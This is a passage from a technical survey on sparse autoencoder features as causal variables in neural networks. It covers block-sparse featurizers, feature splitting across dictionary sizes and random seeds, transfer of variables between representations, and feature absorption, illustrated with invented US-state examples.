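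- The Vanilla version computes all coordinates with a learned encoder and keeps the k blocks with the largest norm ‖z_g‖.
- The Grassmannian version also keeps the k largest blocks, but it makes the directions within a block orthogonal and reuses the decoder as the encoder, apart from a scaling factor.
- The Group Lasso version multiplies each block by max(1 − θ/‖z_g‖, 0), which shrinks all blocks and switches off the weak ones. It adds the sum of the norms to the training loss.

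A block's norm indicates whether the concept is present, and the position within the block indicates which form it takes. For a causal variable, the norm would show whether the variable is "none" or has a value, and the position would give that value. The individual coordinates have no meaning of their own, because rotating the directions in a block and its coordinates together leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Fel and colleagues therefore apply principal component analysis to a block's contributions before interpreting them.

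On synthetic data built as sums of known lines, circles, spheres and similar shapes, the best block for each shape reconstructed between 93% and 97% of its variance, compared with about 53% for a single SAE feature. The data followed the method's assumptions, so the result shows that training can find such blocks when they exist, but not that real networks contain them.

Real activations have no known shapes to check the results against, so Fel and colleagues compared how many bits each method needs to describe them. Grouping features into blocks saves bits largely because there are fewer active units to name. Naming 10 active blocks among 1,000, each with three directions, takes about 78 bits, while naming 30 active features among 3,000 takes about 239. Larger blocks need more bits for their coordinates, so increasing the block size eventually stops shortening the description. For activations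 from DINOv3, a large image model, the description was shortest with 2 to 4 dimensions per block. Even when Fel and colleagues allowed 16 dimensions, blocks used about three on average.

This average comes from an image model, and Fel and colleagues suggest that it may reflect the spatial nature of visual tasks. The shapes discussed above need different numbers of dimensions. A circle fits in two, but the character count needs six to capture 95% of its variance. A list of fifty equidistant states needs 49, so a block of three cannot hold State as a whole. Small blocks are therefore promising for circles and short curves, but a researcher would still have to join the values of a long list.

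The clearest example of a recovered variable is the orientation of curved lines in InceptionV1, an older image classifier. Researchers had previously found neurons, and later SAE features, that each respond to a narrow range of orientations. Fel and colleagues found a single 16-dimensional block that covers all 360 degrees. As the orientation θ makes one full turn, it traces one loop in a plane that accounts for 59% of the block's variance, two loops in a second plane (18%) and three in a third (12%). The position in the second plane is the same for θ and θ + 180°, which explains why some known neurons respond to both orientations.

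### Concepts that split across blocks

A block can hold a whole circle, but training doesn't always place the whole circle in one block. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) tested the Grassmannian version on 128 synthetic features, half of them straight lines and half curved shapes. Every sample combined four features. They used 256 three-dimensional blocks and kept the four strongest for each sample, which should have been ideal conditions. They also trained an SAE of equal size for comparison and grouped its features afterwards using statistics of when they fire.

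| Method | Recovery (R²), features independent | Recovery (R²), features correlated |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, single features | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, grouped by ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE, grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Blocks perform better than SAE features grouped after training, and the advantage grows when different concepts often occur together. Grouping by firing statistics then merges features of different concepts, which is a problem for assembling variables this way from ordinary text. Jerpelea and Ananthram did not test grouping by decoder direction, the method that found the weekday circle.

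But the block method still split some shapes across blocks. A shape usually needed one or two blocks, and in some runs even eight could not recover it. When a shape split in two, the blocks mostly covered complementary directions rather than different stretches of the shape. Changing the number of blocks did not prevent splitting, and allowing eight active blocks instead of four made every feature split. Jerpelea and Ananthram suspect that two blocks begin to learn the same shape early in training and then specialise in what distinguishes them, but they say they don't fully understand the process.

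A complementary split is particularly harmful for interventions because changing only half of the variable can produce a value that nobody intended. Missing a feature from a value group, by comparison, leaves part of the old value in place. Suppose one block holds the horizontal coordinate of the weekday circle and another holds the vertical one, with Monday at (1, 0) and Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43). An experimenter who knows only the first block and changes it from Monday to Thursday produces (−0.90, 0), exactly halfway between the directions of Thursday and Friday.

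Jerpelea and Ananthram propose Tournament Top-K to reduce splitting. For each sample, the method goes through the blocks from strongest to weakest and skips any block whose directions overlap too much with those of an accepted block. Two competing blocks take turns at first, so each has to learn the whole shape. Once their overlap is large enough, the one with more wins keeps the feature. On the correlated data, this raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 0.77 to 0.90.

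Block size remains a problem. Some three-dimensional blocks absorbed up to three unrelated straight-line features, and a dictionary with mixed block sizes did not learn to match block size to shape. On two real image models, most features were spread across several blocks, and Jerpelea and Ananthram had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see an effect.

In *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, Chang and Krutsylo (2026) conclude that giving a block enough room for a concept does not ensure that training gathers the concept there. They use labelled objects in images to guide training. Before training, they give each block the strongest directions from patches that show one kind of object. During training, extra loss terms reward a block for reconstructing the difference between the object and its background, and for responding in the right place.

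With 75 blocks for 75 kinds of object, a language model judged whether the image regions that most strongly activate a block share a specific meaning. They did for 93.4% of the pairs with the paper's method, compared with 67.9% for vanilla blocks trained with the same object losses but without the special starting point and the adjustment of the loss weights. The starting point and the loss weighting therefore added considerably to what the labels achieved alone.

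The benefit was smaller for kinds of object whose labels they had withheld. At a false-alarm rate of about 5%, the best single block for each kind detected it in 66.1% of the image crops that contained it, compared with 59.2% for the guided Vanilla blocks. Most of these blocks also correspond to a single kind of object, such as a baseball glove, which would be one value of an "object" variable in a causal model. Joining the 75 values into that variable would still be a separate step.

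## Dictionary size, random seed and the splitting of values

The features available for the variable State depend on the dictionary as well as on the network. An experimenter who trains a second SAE on the same activations, with more features or a different random seed, gets different features and has to assemble the variable again. Texas may now have three features instead of one, and Wyoming may have a feature for the first time.

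### Splitting and missing values

Researchers at Anthropic first reported feature splitting in 2023, in a study of a one-layer transformer. One of their examples, retold in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025), is a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary, three features replaced it. One fired on the letters in base64 text, one on the digits, and one on stretches that encode plain text.

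In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found the same effect in a production model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on its middle layer. The smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake features with no nearby counterpart in the smallest one.

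Templeton and colleagues tested whether a concept had a feature by running the model on a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and taking the five features most active on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet described each feature from the text that activates it, and a person judged whether the description singled out the concept. In the largest dictionary, they found features for only about 60% of the London boroughs, although the model can list all the boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. Some of the missing features may exist outside the top five, but the dictionary is probably incomplete.

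Whether a dictionary has a feature for a concept depends largely on how often the concept occurs. Templeton and colleagues took 100 to 200 names each of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and counted how often they occur in text like the SAEs' training data. A dictionary was more likely than not to have a feature for a concept if the concept's frequency was above a threshold slightly below 1/n, where n is the number of live features (those that fire at least once in 10 million tokens). The three dictionaries had about 1.0, 2.7 and 12 million live features, because many features in the larger ones never fired. A state whose name occurs once in eight million tokens would therefore probably have a feature only in the largest dictionary. A dictionary would need about a billion live features to be likely to have one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

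These measurements are from 2024 and cover one layer of one model. They also do not show whether frequency in the SAE's training data or in the language model's training data is what matters, because the two were very similar.

A dictionary that lacks a feature for a value may still represent that value through a combination of other features. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large cities that are not capitals and a feature for places in New York State would together specify New York City. A rare state might also appear as a combination of broader features, such as "western US" and "sparsely populated". An experimenter could read the state from that combination, but the broader features can't form a separate value group because other states use them too.

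### One variable in three dictionaries

An invented example shows how dictionary size affects the variable. As in the earlier example, the first coordinate of the activations stands for "a US state" and the second for "Texas as opposed to California". The activation vector is (6, 2, 0) on the Dallas prompt and (6, −2, 0) on the Oakland prompt.

The small dictionary has a single feature for US states, with direction (3, 0, 0). It fires at 2 on both prompts and rebuilds both vectors as (6, 0, 0). The difference between Texas and California is entirely in the reconstruction error. An interchange intervention from Oakland to Dallas replaces an activation of 2 with the same value, so the network still answers "Austin". The only variable an experimenter can build here has the values "a state" and "none". It may be useful for testing whether a text is about the United States, but it can't be the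 step between City and Capital.

The medium dictionary has one feature for each common state and none for Wyoming. On a prompt about Cheyenne, the cell map returns "none", or perhaps Colorado if that feature fires a little. The experimenter can't set the state to Wyoming because there is no feature to write. The experimenter can only partly change Wyoming to Texas, because adding the Texas direction leaves the information about Wyoming in the error, and the two states may compete. Copying the error from the source prompt as well would replace the whole activation vector and no longer test the cell.

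Missing values also limit the success rate of a swap experiment. If ten of the fifty states have no feature, both states have one in only 40 × 39 = 1,560 of the 2,450 ordered pairs. Even with perfect groups, about 64% of the swaps would then succeed, or up to 80% if adding the new state's feature always overrides whatever remains of the old state.

The large dictionary has several features per state, divided by context. Texas has one each for geography, sport and history, and each fires at 9 in its own context and at 0 elsewhere. An experimenter can still read the variable by summing the features, because the total for Texas is 9 in every context. Setting the variable is harder because the correct feature values depend on the context. For a question about capitals, the experimenter should write (9, 0, 0). Writing each feature's average over an even mixture of contexts would produce (3, 3,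 3), with the geography feature at a third of its usual strength.

| Dictionary | Values | Cell of State | Changing Texas to California on the Dallas prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | "a state", "none" | one feature | impossible |
| Medium | common states, "none" | one feature per common state | Texas off, California on |
| Large | all states, "none" | several features per state | Texas-in-geography off, California-in-geography on |

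The large dictionary also makes it harder to form the value groups. Texas-in-geography and Texas-in-sport rarely fire together, and neither do Texas-in-geography and California-in-geography. Co-activation therefore can't be used to determine whether two features represent the same value or different values of one variable. The causal criterion of Chalupka and colleagues can, at least in principle, because it compares the effects of writing each feature into the same prompt. If only the geography feature for Texas produces "Austin", the sport feature does not belong in the value group for this question.

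### New features and finer features

There are two ways to interpret the eleven San Francisco features. The model may represent eleven things separately, and the small dictionary may have combined them because it had too few features. In that case, larger dictionaries come closer to the model's own units. Or the model may represent San Francisco and, say, tourism separately, and the large dictionary may have a feature for the combination because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for two. Larger dictionaries would then move further from the model's units.

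Leask and colleagues looked for evidence of both. They used eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. In a procedure they call stitching, they insert a feature from a larger SAE into a smaller one and check whether the reconstruction improves. Suppose the smaller SAE leaves an error e on some input, and the new feature adds a·d, where d has length 1. Leaving aside a small adjustment of the bias, the squared error changes from ‖e‖² to

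‖e − a·d‖² = ‖e‖² − 2a(e·d) + a²

so the reconstruction improves only if e·d is greater than a/2. In other words, at least half of what the feature adds must have been missing. If the smaller SAE already represents the same thing, the stitched SAE counts it twice and the error grows.

Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues use decoder similarity as a shortcut. They call a feature novel if its cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller SAE is below 0.7 (0.4 for Gemma), and otherwise treat it as a reconstruction feature. Inserting novel features usually reduced the error. Before adding a reconstruction feature, they have to remove its counterparts in the smaller SAE, so they link similar features across the two SAEs and swap each connected group as a whole. They went from 768 features to 12,288 by adding the novel features and then swapping these groups,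 and on average both kinds of step improved the reconstruction.

Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3. When this feature was active, the smaller SAE's error rose by 0.59 compared with other inputs, about twice the rise for the larger SAE. Smaller dictionaries therefore miss some information altogether. The count of 657 depends on the similarity threshold, which Leask and colleagues chose after exploring the data.

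Some reconstruction features resembled several features of the smaller SAE, as one would expect if they were combinations of those features. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes. Six features can represent three colours and three shapes, with two active for a blue square. With nine features, one for each combination, only one needs to be active. A larger dictionary has room for all nine, and using them lowers the sparsity penalty.

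Combinations are a greater problem for causal variables than ordinary splitting is. With the six features, Colour and Shape have separate cells, but with the nine, the feature for blue squares carries both values and can go into only one cell. If all nine go into Colour's cell, none are left for reading Shape. There is also no fixed pattern that means "red", so to change blue to red the experimenter has to turn on "red square" for a square and "red circle" for a circle.

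To look for combinations in a real dictionary, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. It rebuilds each of the 49,152 directions from a dictionary of 2,304 parts, using four on average. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. Given the descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options in 73% of cases, against 20% by chance. The parts also resembled the features of an SAE of similar size trained directly on the network.

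These results support the second interpretation for many features, but they don't settle it. The meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the parts leave out nearly half of what distinguishes the features. Also, even where a decomposition shows that two directions overlap, the network may not use the overlap. For instance, the feature for the Android operating system has a part for Californian cities, but only an intervention could show whether writing that feature into a prompt pushes the state slightly towards California or has no effect on it.

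Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and they advise researchers to try several sizes and choose one that suits the task. For State, that would be a dictionary large enough to have a feature for every state but small enough that few features combine a state with a topic. Such a size may not exist, because text mentions some states far more often than others. As the dictionary grows, Texas may be split by topic before Wyoming has a feature. An experimenter could then stitch the Wyoming feature from a larger dictionary into a smaller one.

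### When one circle takes up the dictionary

Training divides a limited number of features among all the concepts in the data. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model this as a problem of allocation. If concept i occurs on a share pᵢ of the inputs and receives nᵢ features, the SAE minimises

p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …  with n₁ + n₂ + … = N

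where Lᵢ(n) is the loss on concept i when it has n features, and N is the size of the dictionary. For a concept that is simply present or absent, the first feature removes most of the loss and a second one gains nothing. The best solution is then to give one feature to each of the N most common concepts. This fits the finding of Templeton and colleagues that the rare concepts are the ones missing.

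A circle or curve can behave differently. Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points from a plain circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as dozens of features covered ever shorter arcs. If extra features on a common curve keep lowering the loss in this way, an SAE may reach a lower total loss by using its features there and leaving rare concepts without any. In the causal model, this could mean a finely divided character count and no features for Wyoming.

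Whether this happens depends on two rates. Suppose that the frequency of the i-th most common concept is proportional to i^(−(1+α)), and that the loss on every concept falls as n^(−β). If β is greater than α, the number of concepts with at least one feature grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α, it grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as large covers only about five times as many concepts. In one simulation, Michaud and colleagues made the most common concept a curve of this kind and all the others simple. A dictionary of 100 million features then covered only 3 million concepts.

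They do not claim that real SAEs behave this way, because nobody knows α or β for a real network. They infer an α of about 0.5 to 0.7 from how steeply firing frequencies fall in two public SAEs for Gemma 2. This estimate looks doubtful, because the slopes they measured were −0.57 and −0.74, and the slope in their own formula is −(1 + α), which would make α negative. They measured a β of about 0.05 on hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions.

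The best reason for optimism is that when Michaud and colleagues let their synthetic data vary in distance from the centre as well as position on the sphere, the loss stopped falling after about two features per dimension. The weekday circle of Engels and colleagues also varies in radius, since intensity stretches it into a cone. The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku had ten features in a dictionary of 10 million, which is also a very small share.

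Michaud and colleagues also checked directly for crowding. If thousands of features shared one curve, many decoder directions would be nearly identical to a neighbour. Few decoder directions in the Gemma SAEs were this close, and in one case the researchers examined closely, every feature with a near-identical neighbour had one that never fired. An image classifier had more near-identical pairs, but these may simply be duplicates.

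### Two seeds, two dictionaries

Even at a fixed dictionary size, the features depend on the random seed used to start training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs that differed only in their seed. Both were trained on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, with the same text in the same order. Features have no fixed numbering, so Paulo and Belrose paired them using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest average similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

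By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their 32,768 features. SAEs for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared 30%. Even with nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a given SAE had no match in any of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched features are meaningful. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict quite accurately where it fires. Its assigned partner in the other run has a similarity of only 0.10 and fires on fragments of words. On average, though, features found in more runs were easier to interpret. Overlap between runs decreased with dictionary size and increased with longer training.

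Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reply in *Position* that consistency can be much higher, and that researchers should report it routinely, as they already report reconstruction error. They measure it as the average cosine similarity (ignoring sign) between matched decoder directions. They obtained 0.80 for TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest activations on each input.

| | Paulo and Belrose | Song and colleagues |
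|---|---|---|
| Model | Pythia 160M | Pythia 160M |
| Dictionary size | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Training text | 8 billion tokens | 500 million tokens |
| Directions compared | encoder and decoder | decoder |
| Measure | share of features with a close match | average similarity |
| Result | 42% | 0.80 |

Part of the disagreement comes from the measure. If 60% of the pairs were identical and the other 40% had a similarity of 0.5, the average would be 0.80, even though that 40% would count as different. But the measure can't explain all of the disagreement. Song and colleagues found that 83% of their pairs had a similarity above 0.58, so their features do seem to match better. They used a smaller dictionary, which Paulo and Belrose found increases overlap, and they chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency. Their shorter training, however, should have reduced the overlap.

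Paulo and Belrose also found that TopK SAEs overlap less than ordinary SAEs with a penalty on total activation, while Song and colleagues found the opposite. Song and colleagues attribute the low score of ordinary SAEs partly to their many rarely active features. The two studies used different models, layers and settings, so it is too early to choose an architecture for its stability.

Song and colleagues support their position with a theorem about sparse dictionaries. Two dictionaries must have the same features, up to order and scaling, if both reconstruct the data perfectly with at most k active features, if no two such sparse patterns produce the same vector in either dictionary, and if the data are rich enough. In the theorem's example, k·C² points are enough, where C is the number of ways to choose k features from the dictionary. For 16 features with three active, that is 3 × 560² =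 940,800 points. Song and colleagues used 50,000 points in an experiment of this size, and the TopK SAE still matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for an ordinary SAE. The conditions are therefore stricter than necessary in practice, but the theorem gives no guarantee for an SAE with thousands of features and a reconstruction error.

Another of their simulations, which is closer to the problem of assembling variables, used an SAE with 160 features on data built from 80 directions. The best match for each true direction had an average similarity of 0.95, but the dictionaries from two runs matched each other at only 0.77. When an SAE has more features than it needs, each run can recover the true directions and still learn a different set of near-equivalent features. A value group could likewise be stable as a whole even if its individual features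 change between runs. One run might divide Texas into geography, sport and history, and another into cities, politics and everything else, while the two groups carry the same information overall.

Features for rare values would be less consistent across seeds. In the Pythia SAEs of Song and colleagues, features that fired up to 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51 across runs, compared with 0.89 for those that fired between about 1,200 and 26,700 times. So the states most likely to have no feature are also the ones whose features, if they exist, are most likely to change with the seed.

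Both studies compare individual features, so neither tests whether a variable like State stays the same when the seed changes. An experimenter could assemble State separately in two SAEs trained with different seeds, then check whether the two cell maps return the same state on new prompts and whether the two setting rules produce the same answers. If they do, it matters little that half of the features have no match in the other SAE.

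### Changes that leave a variable intact

When a representation changes, the experimenter would rather carry the variable over than assemble it again. Zaghw and colleagues worked out which changes always allow this. They start with features already divided into blocks V(1), …, V(B), each the cell of one high-level variable. Let τ be the map from the features to all the variables, and let T be a bijection, an invertible map from settings of the old features to settings of the new ones.

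To read the variables after the change, one first undoes T, so the new reading map is τ ∘ T⁻¹. An intervention I becomes T ∘ I ∘ T⁻¹, which means translating back, intervening and translating forward. The causal model's predictions remain correct under this translation, but the variables may no longer have separate cells, and setting a variable may no longer mean writing fixed numbers into a block.

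The theorem identifies the changes that avoid both problems. For a bijection T and a reordering σ of the coordinates, the following two statements are equivalent:

- Every abstraction built on the blocks still has one cell per variable after the change, and the cell that was V(b) is now σ(V(b)).
- T = σ ∘ D, where D applies a separate bijection D(b) within each block.

An experimenter may therefore transform the contents of a block in any reversible way and exchange coordinates that have the same possible values, provided they update the record of which coordinates belong to which variable. For example, they may rotate the axes of a weekday circle inside its block. Mixing two blocks, however, can cause problems for some abstractions.

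Zaghw and colleagues show what can go wrong with two binary variables, which one can think of as State and Language. Let X₁ be 0 for Texas and 1 for California, and X₂ be 0 for English and 1 for French. The change of representation is

T(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₂)

where ⊕ is the exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1.

| State (X₁) | Language (X₂) | Y₁ | Y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
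| Texas (0) | English (0) | 0 | 0 |
| Texas (0) | French (1) | 1 | 1 |
| California (1) | English (0) | 1 | 0 |
| California (1) | French (1) | 0 | 1 |

Each of the four cases has its own pair of new values, so no information is lost. But the state is now given by y₁ ⊕ y₂, so State needs both new coordinates. Language also needs Y₂, so the cells would overlap. Setting the state to Texas used to mean writing 0 into X₁. It now means copying the current value of Y₂ into Y₁, which is not a hard intervention on the new features because the value written is no longer a constant.

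The nine features for coloured shapes fail for the same reason. With exactly one colour and one shape, the nine features and the six features describe the same nine cases, and each set translates into the other without loss. But each of the nine features combines a colour with a shape, so setting the colour requires looking up the shape first. The theorem thus distinguishes two cases that are usually both called "feature splitting". Dividing Texas into finer features inside the cell of State can be harmless, but combining Texas with a topic that has its own variable destroys the separate cells.

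The guarantee covers every abstraction on the blocks, so a change that violates it may still leave a particular abstraction intact. Suppose a variable is the XOR of two features in its block, and the change adds the value of a third feature, from another block, to both. The two additions cancel, and the variable can still be read from its own block. An experimenter who cares about only one variable has to check whether it survives the change.

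### Carrying an intervention from one network to another

To illustrate the theorem, Zaghw and colleagues trained autoencoders on synthetic data with two hidden pairs of numbers, (s₁, u₁) and (s₂, u₂). Each observation is a sum of two nonlinear functions, one for each pair. The autoencoders have two blocks of two coordinates, and each block has its own decoder, matching the structure of the data. The high-level model contains only s₁ and s₂. The numbers u₁ and u₂ represent everything else that a block encodes, such as the topic in a feature for Texas.

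They trained one reference autoencoder and ten others from different seeds. Before any intervention, they discarded those whose normalised reconstruction error was above 0.01, which left the reference and only four of the others. They then used labelled examples to learn which block of the reference encodes which variable, and fitted a linear cell map (with a constant term) to each. They matched blocks in the other autoencoders without labels, by encoding the same observations with both models and checking which blocks predict each other.

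Zaghw and colleagues' setting rule is to choose the setting closest to the current one within the fibre of the new value. This changes s₁ while disturbing u₁ as little as possible, unlike writing an average or copying a source. They then use the fitted map to translate the edited block into the other autoencoder, and decode the result.

Because the data are synthetic, the observation that would result from changing only s₁ or s₂ can be computed exactly. The error against this ideal was about 0.007 in the reference model and at most 0.012 in the four others. Those four already had a reconstruction error of nearly 0.008 without any intervention, so the transfer added little. The test is fairly demanding, since an edit that set s₁ correctly but altered u₁ would also have increased the error.

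The result covers only four of the ten training runs. The other six were rejected because they did not reconstruct the data well enough, even with an architecture made for these data. All the models also had the same two blocks of two coordinates, so there was no splitting to deal with.

Two SAEs do not meet the theorem's assumptions. If one is larger than the other, there is usually no bijection between their features. In the invented example, the small dictionary has the same activation for Texas and California, so its activations can't be used to determine which of the two features was active in the medium dictionary. Even if two SAEs have the same size but different seeds, each leaves out different information in its reconstruction error, so a map fitted between them will be approximate at best.

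The theorem also assumes the blocks and a correct abstraction are known, and finding them is the main difficulty with dictionary features. It applies to exact abstractions, while every swap in a real language model has been approximate. An experimenter can still use the procedure by fitting a map between the State cells of two SAEs on a shared set of prompts, translating an edit from one to the other, and comparing the network's answers. If this fails, the second SAE may lack a feature for the new state, its features may combine states with topics, or the experimenter may have left some of its features out of the cell.

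## Absorption, sparsity settings and the designs meant to prevent it

Feature absorption, described by Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) in *A is for Absorption*, is harder to notice than feature splitting. When a larger dictionary splits a feature, a researcher can still find the pieces. In absorption, the general feature remains and looks right on every example the researcher inspects, but it does not fire on some of the cases it should cover. The paper's main example is a feature for words that start with S, which fires on most such words but not on "short". The dictionary has a separate feature for "short" that also supplies the information about the first letter.

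### The first-letter test

Spelling is a convenient test because answers are easy to check, so researchers can count the words a feature misses. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B a few examples, such as "tartan" with the letter T, and then asked for the first letter of a new word, which the model usually gets right. To check whether the activation vector at the new word contained this information, they trained a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on labelled examples) for each letter. They then looked for matching features in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 features each.

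In one of these SAEs, with an L0 (average number of active features per token) of 59, the feature for S has an F1 score of 0.81. F1 combines precision, the share of firings that are correct, with recall, the share of relevant cases on which the feature fires. On "short", the S feature does not fire, but the "short" feature does. The direction of the "short" feature has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the S feature's similarity. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of "starts with S". Silencing it changed the model's answer far more than silencing any other feature. After Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the feature, silencing it no longer had a significant effect.

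To measure how often this happens, they use a four-step procedure:

1. Find the features for a letter, adding one at a time as long as each raises F1 by more than 0.03. This allows for harmless splits, such as one feature for capital L and another for lowercase l.
2. Collect the words on which all these features are silent although the probe gives the right letter.
3. For each word, estimate how much the score of the correct letter would fall, relative to the other letters, if each active feature were silent.
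4. Count the word as absorbed if the most influential feature has a similarity above 0.025 with the probe and leads the next feature by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the several hundred SAEs they tested, including some they had trained on two other models. The rate rose with the number of features in the dictionary and fell as L0 increased. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports the same trend for SAEs of three sizes, averaged over the 26 letters. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) measured a high rate, 0.49, for an SAE with 65,536 features and an L0 of 40.

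The original criterion probably underestimates absorption. It misses words where two features jointly represent the letter or where the main feature still fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the last token and silencing a feature at the word has no effect.

Chanin and colleagues also tried to set the letter by silencing the feature for the true letter and raising the feature for a randomly chosen one to its average activation. This worked best in layers 7 to 9, at an L0 of 75 to 150, and better with 16,000 features than with 65,000. These averages hide that the edit worked completely on some words and had no effect on others. Absorption would produce such a pattern, but they did not check whether the unaffected words were the absorbed ones.

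### Why training favours absorption

The proof concerns two concepts, a parent and a child. Let p be the direction for "a US state" and c the direction for "Texas", orthogonal and of length 1. The child never occurs without the parent, so an input contains p alone, p + c, or neither. The SAE has a general and a specific feature, whose weights depend on a degree of absorption δ between 0 and 1:

| Feature | Encoder weights | Decoder direction |
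|---|---|---|
| General | p − δc | p |
| Specific | c | c + δp |

On the input p, the general feature fires at 1 and the specific one is silent, so the SAE returns p. On p + c, the general feature fires at 1 − δ and the specific one at 1. The reconstruction is

(1 − δ)p + (c + δp) = p + c

which is perfect for every δ. But the total activation on this input is 2 − δ. If p + c occurs with probability q, moving from no absorption (δ = 0) to full absorption (δ = 1) lowers the expected sparsity loss by q and leaves the reconstruction error at zero. Training therefore favours full absorption, where the general feature is silent on Texas.

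The proof lets the specific feature's direction grow longer as δ increases, which many SAEs don't allow. If both directions must have length 1, the specific feature has to fire at √(1 + δ²) to compensate, and the total becomes 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²). This total still falls steadily from 2 to about 1.41 as δ goes from 0 to 1, so the conclusion holds, though the reduction is smaller.

Small simulations confirm that training finds this solution. With four directions that occurred independently, an SAE with four features recovered all of them. When one direction occurred only together with another, the SAE learned the absorbed version of that pair. Varying the strength of the parent slightly led to partial absorption:

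| Strength of parent and child | General feature | Specific feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 and 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 and 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 and 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.26 |

These values match the formulas above with δ = 0.78. Full absorption would fix the ratio of parent to child, so the SAE keeps some of the general feature as a correction. Partial absorption also appeared when the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time. Absorption occurred too in an SAE that limits the number of active features instead of penalising activation, because leaving the general feature inactive allows another feature to be active.

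### A general feature that is silent on Texas

Suppose an experimenter wants a variable "is a US state", with the values "state" and "none", and the dictionary has a general feature that seems to represent it. The experimenter tests it on 1,000 prompts, of which 60 name Texas, 440 name other states and 500 name no state. The general feature has been absorbed on Texas:

| | General feature on | General feature off |
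|---|---|---|
| Texas feature on | 0 | 60 |
| Texas feature off | 440 | 500 |

A cell map that uses only the general feature returns "none" on 560 prompts and is wrong on 60 of them. Its overall accuracy is 94% and its precision is 100%, but its accuracy on Texas is zero. Inspecting the text on which the feature fires would not reveal the fault, because all 440 firings are correct.

Setting the variable fails on the same 60 prompts. As in the earlier example, the first coordinate of an activation vector stands for "a US state" and the second for "Texas as opposed to California". The general feature has direction (3, 0, 0), and the Texas feature, after absorption, has direction (3, 1, 0). On a Texas prompt the vector is (6, 2, 0), which the Texas feature reconstructs alone by firing at 2. To set the variable to "none", the experimenter sets the general feature to zero, but it is already at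 zero, so the first coordinate stays at 6.

Absorption also disturbs swaps between states. Suppose the California feature has absorbed nothing and has direction (0, −1, 0). A California prompt then activates the general feature and the California feature, both at 2, and gives (6, −2, 0). Replacing the Texas feature with the California feature on a Texas prompt gives (0, −2, 0), which has the California content but lacks "a US state". Replacing the California feature with the Texas feature on a California prompt leaves the general feature on, so the Texas feature adds "a US state" a second time and the result is (12, 2, 0).

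Grouping by co-activation can't link the "a US state" feature to the "Texas" feature because the two never fire together. If they were independent, they would both fire on about 26 of the 1,000 prompts. Their firing is therefore negatively correlated, as it is for the Texas and California features. A method that looks for mutually exclusive features would treat "a US state" and "Texas" as alternative values of one variable. The general feature is also missing from the attribution graph of a Texas prompt.

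The experimenter can fix this by adding the Texas feature to the cell and returning "state" if either feature fires, which makes the reading correct on all 1,000 prompts. Silencing both features sets the variable to "none", but it also removes whatever else the Texas feature represents. Removing only that feature's "US state" component is more precise and leaves (0, 2, 0). This precision matters more for spelling, where changing the first letter of "short" should not affect its meaning.

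To make this repair, the experimenter must already know that Texas is a state, that the general feature does not activate on it, and which feature activates instead. This is easy to check with a list of the fifty states, but nobody has a complete list of cases for a concept such as deceptive behaviour. In the invented example, the two decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.95, which would reveal the link, but the "short" feature's similarity of 0.12 with the probe would be easy to overlook.

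Absorption can also happen one level down, when a city feature absorbs a state. If the dictionary has a feature for Dallas, that feature may absorb "Texas", and the Texas feature then does not activate on Dallas prompts. The cell map for State returns "none" although the network represents the state. The Dallas feature carries values of both City and State, so the two variables no longer have separate cells.

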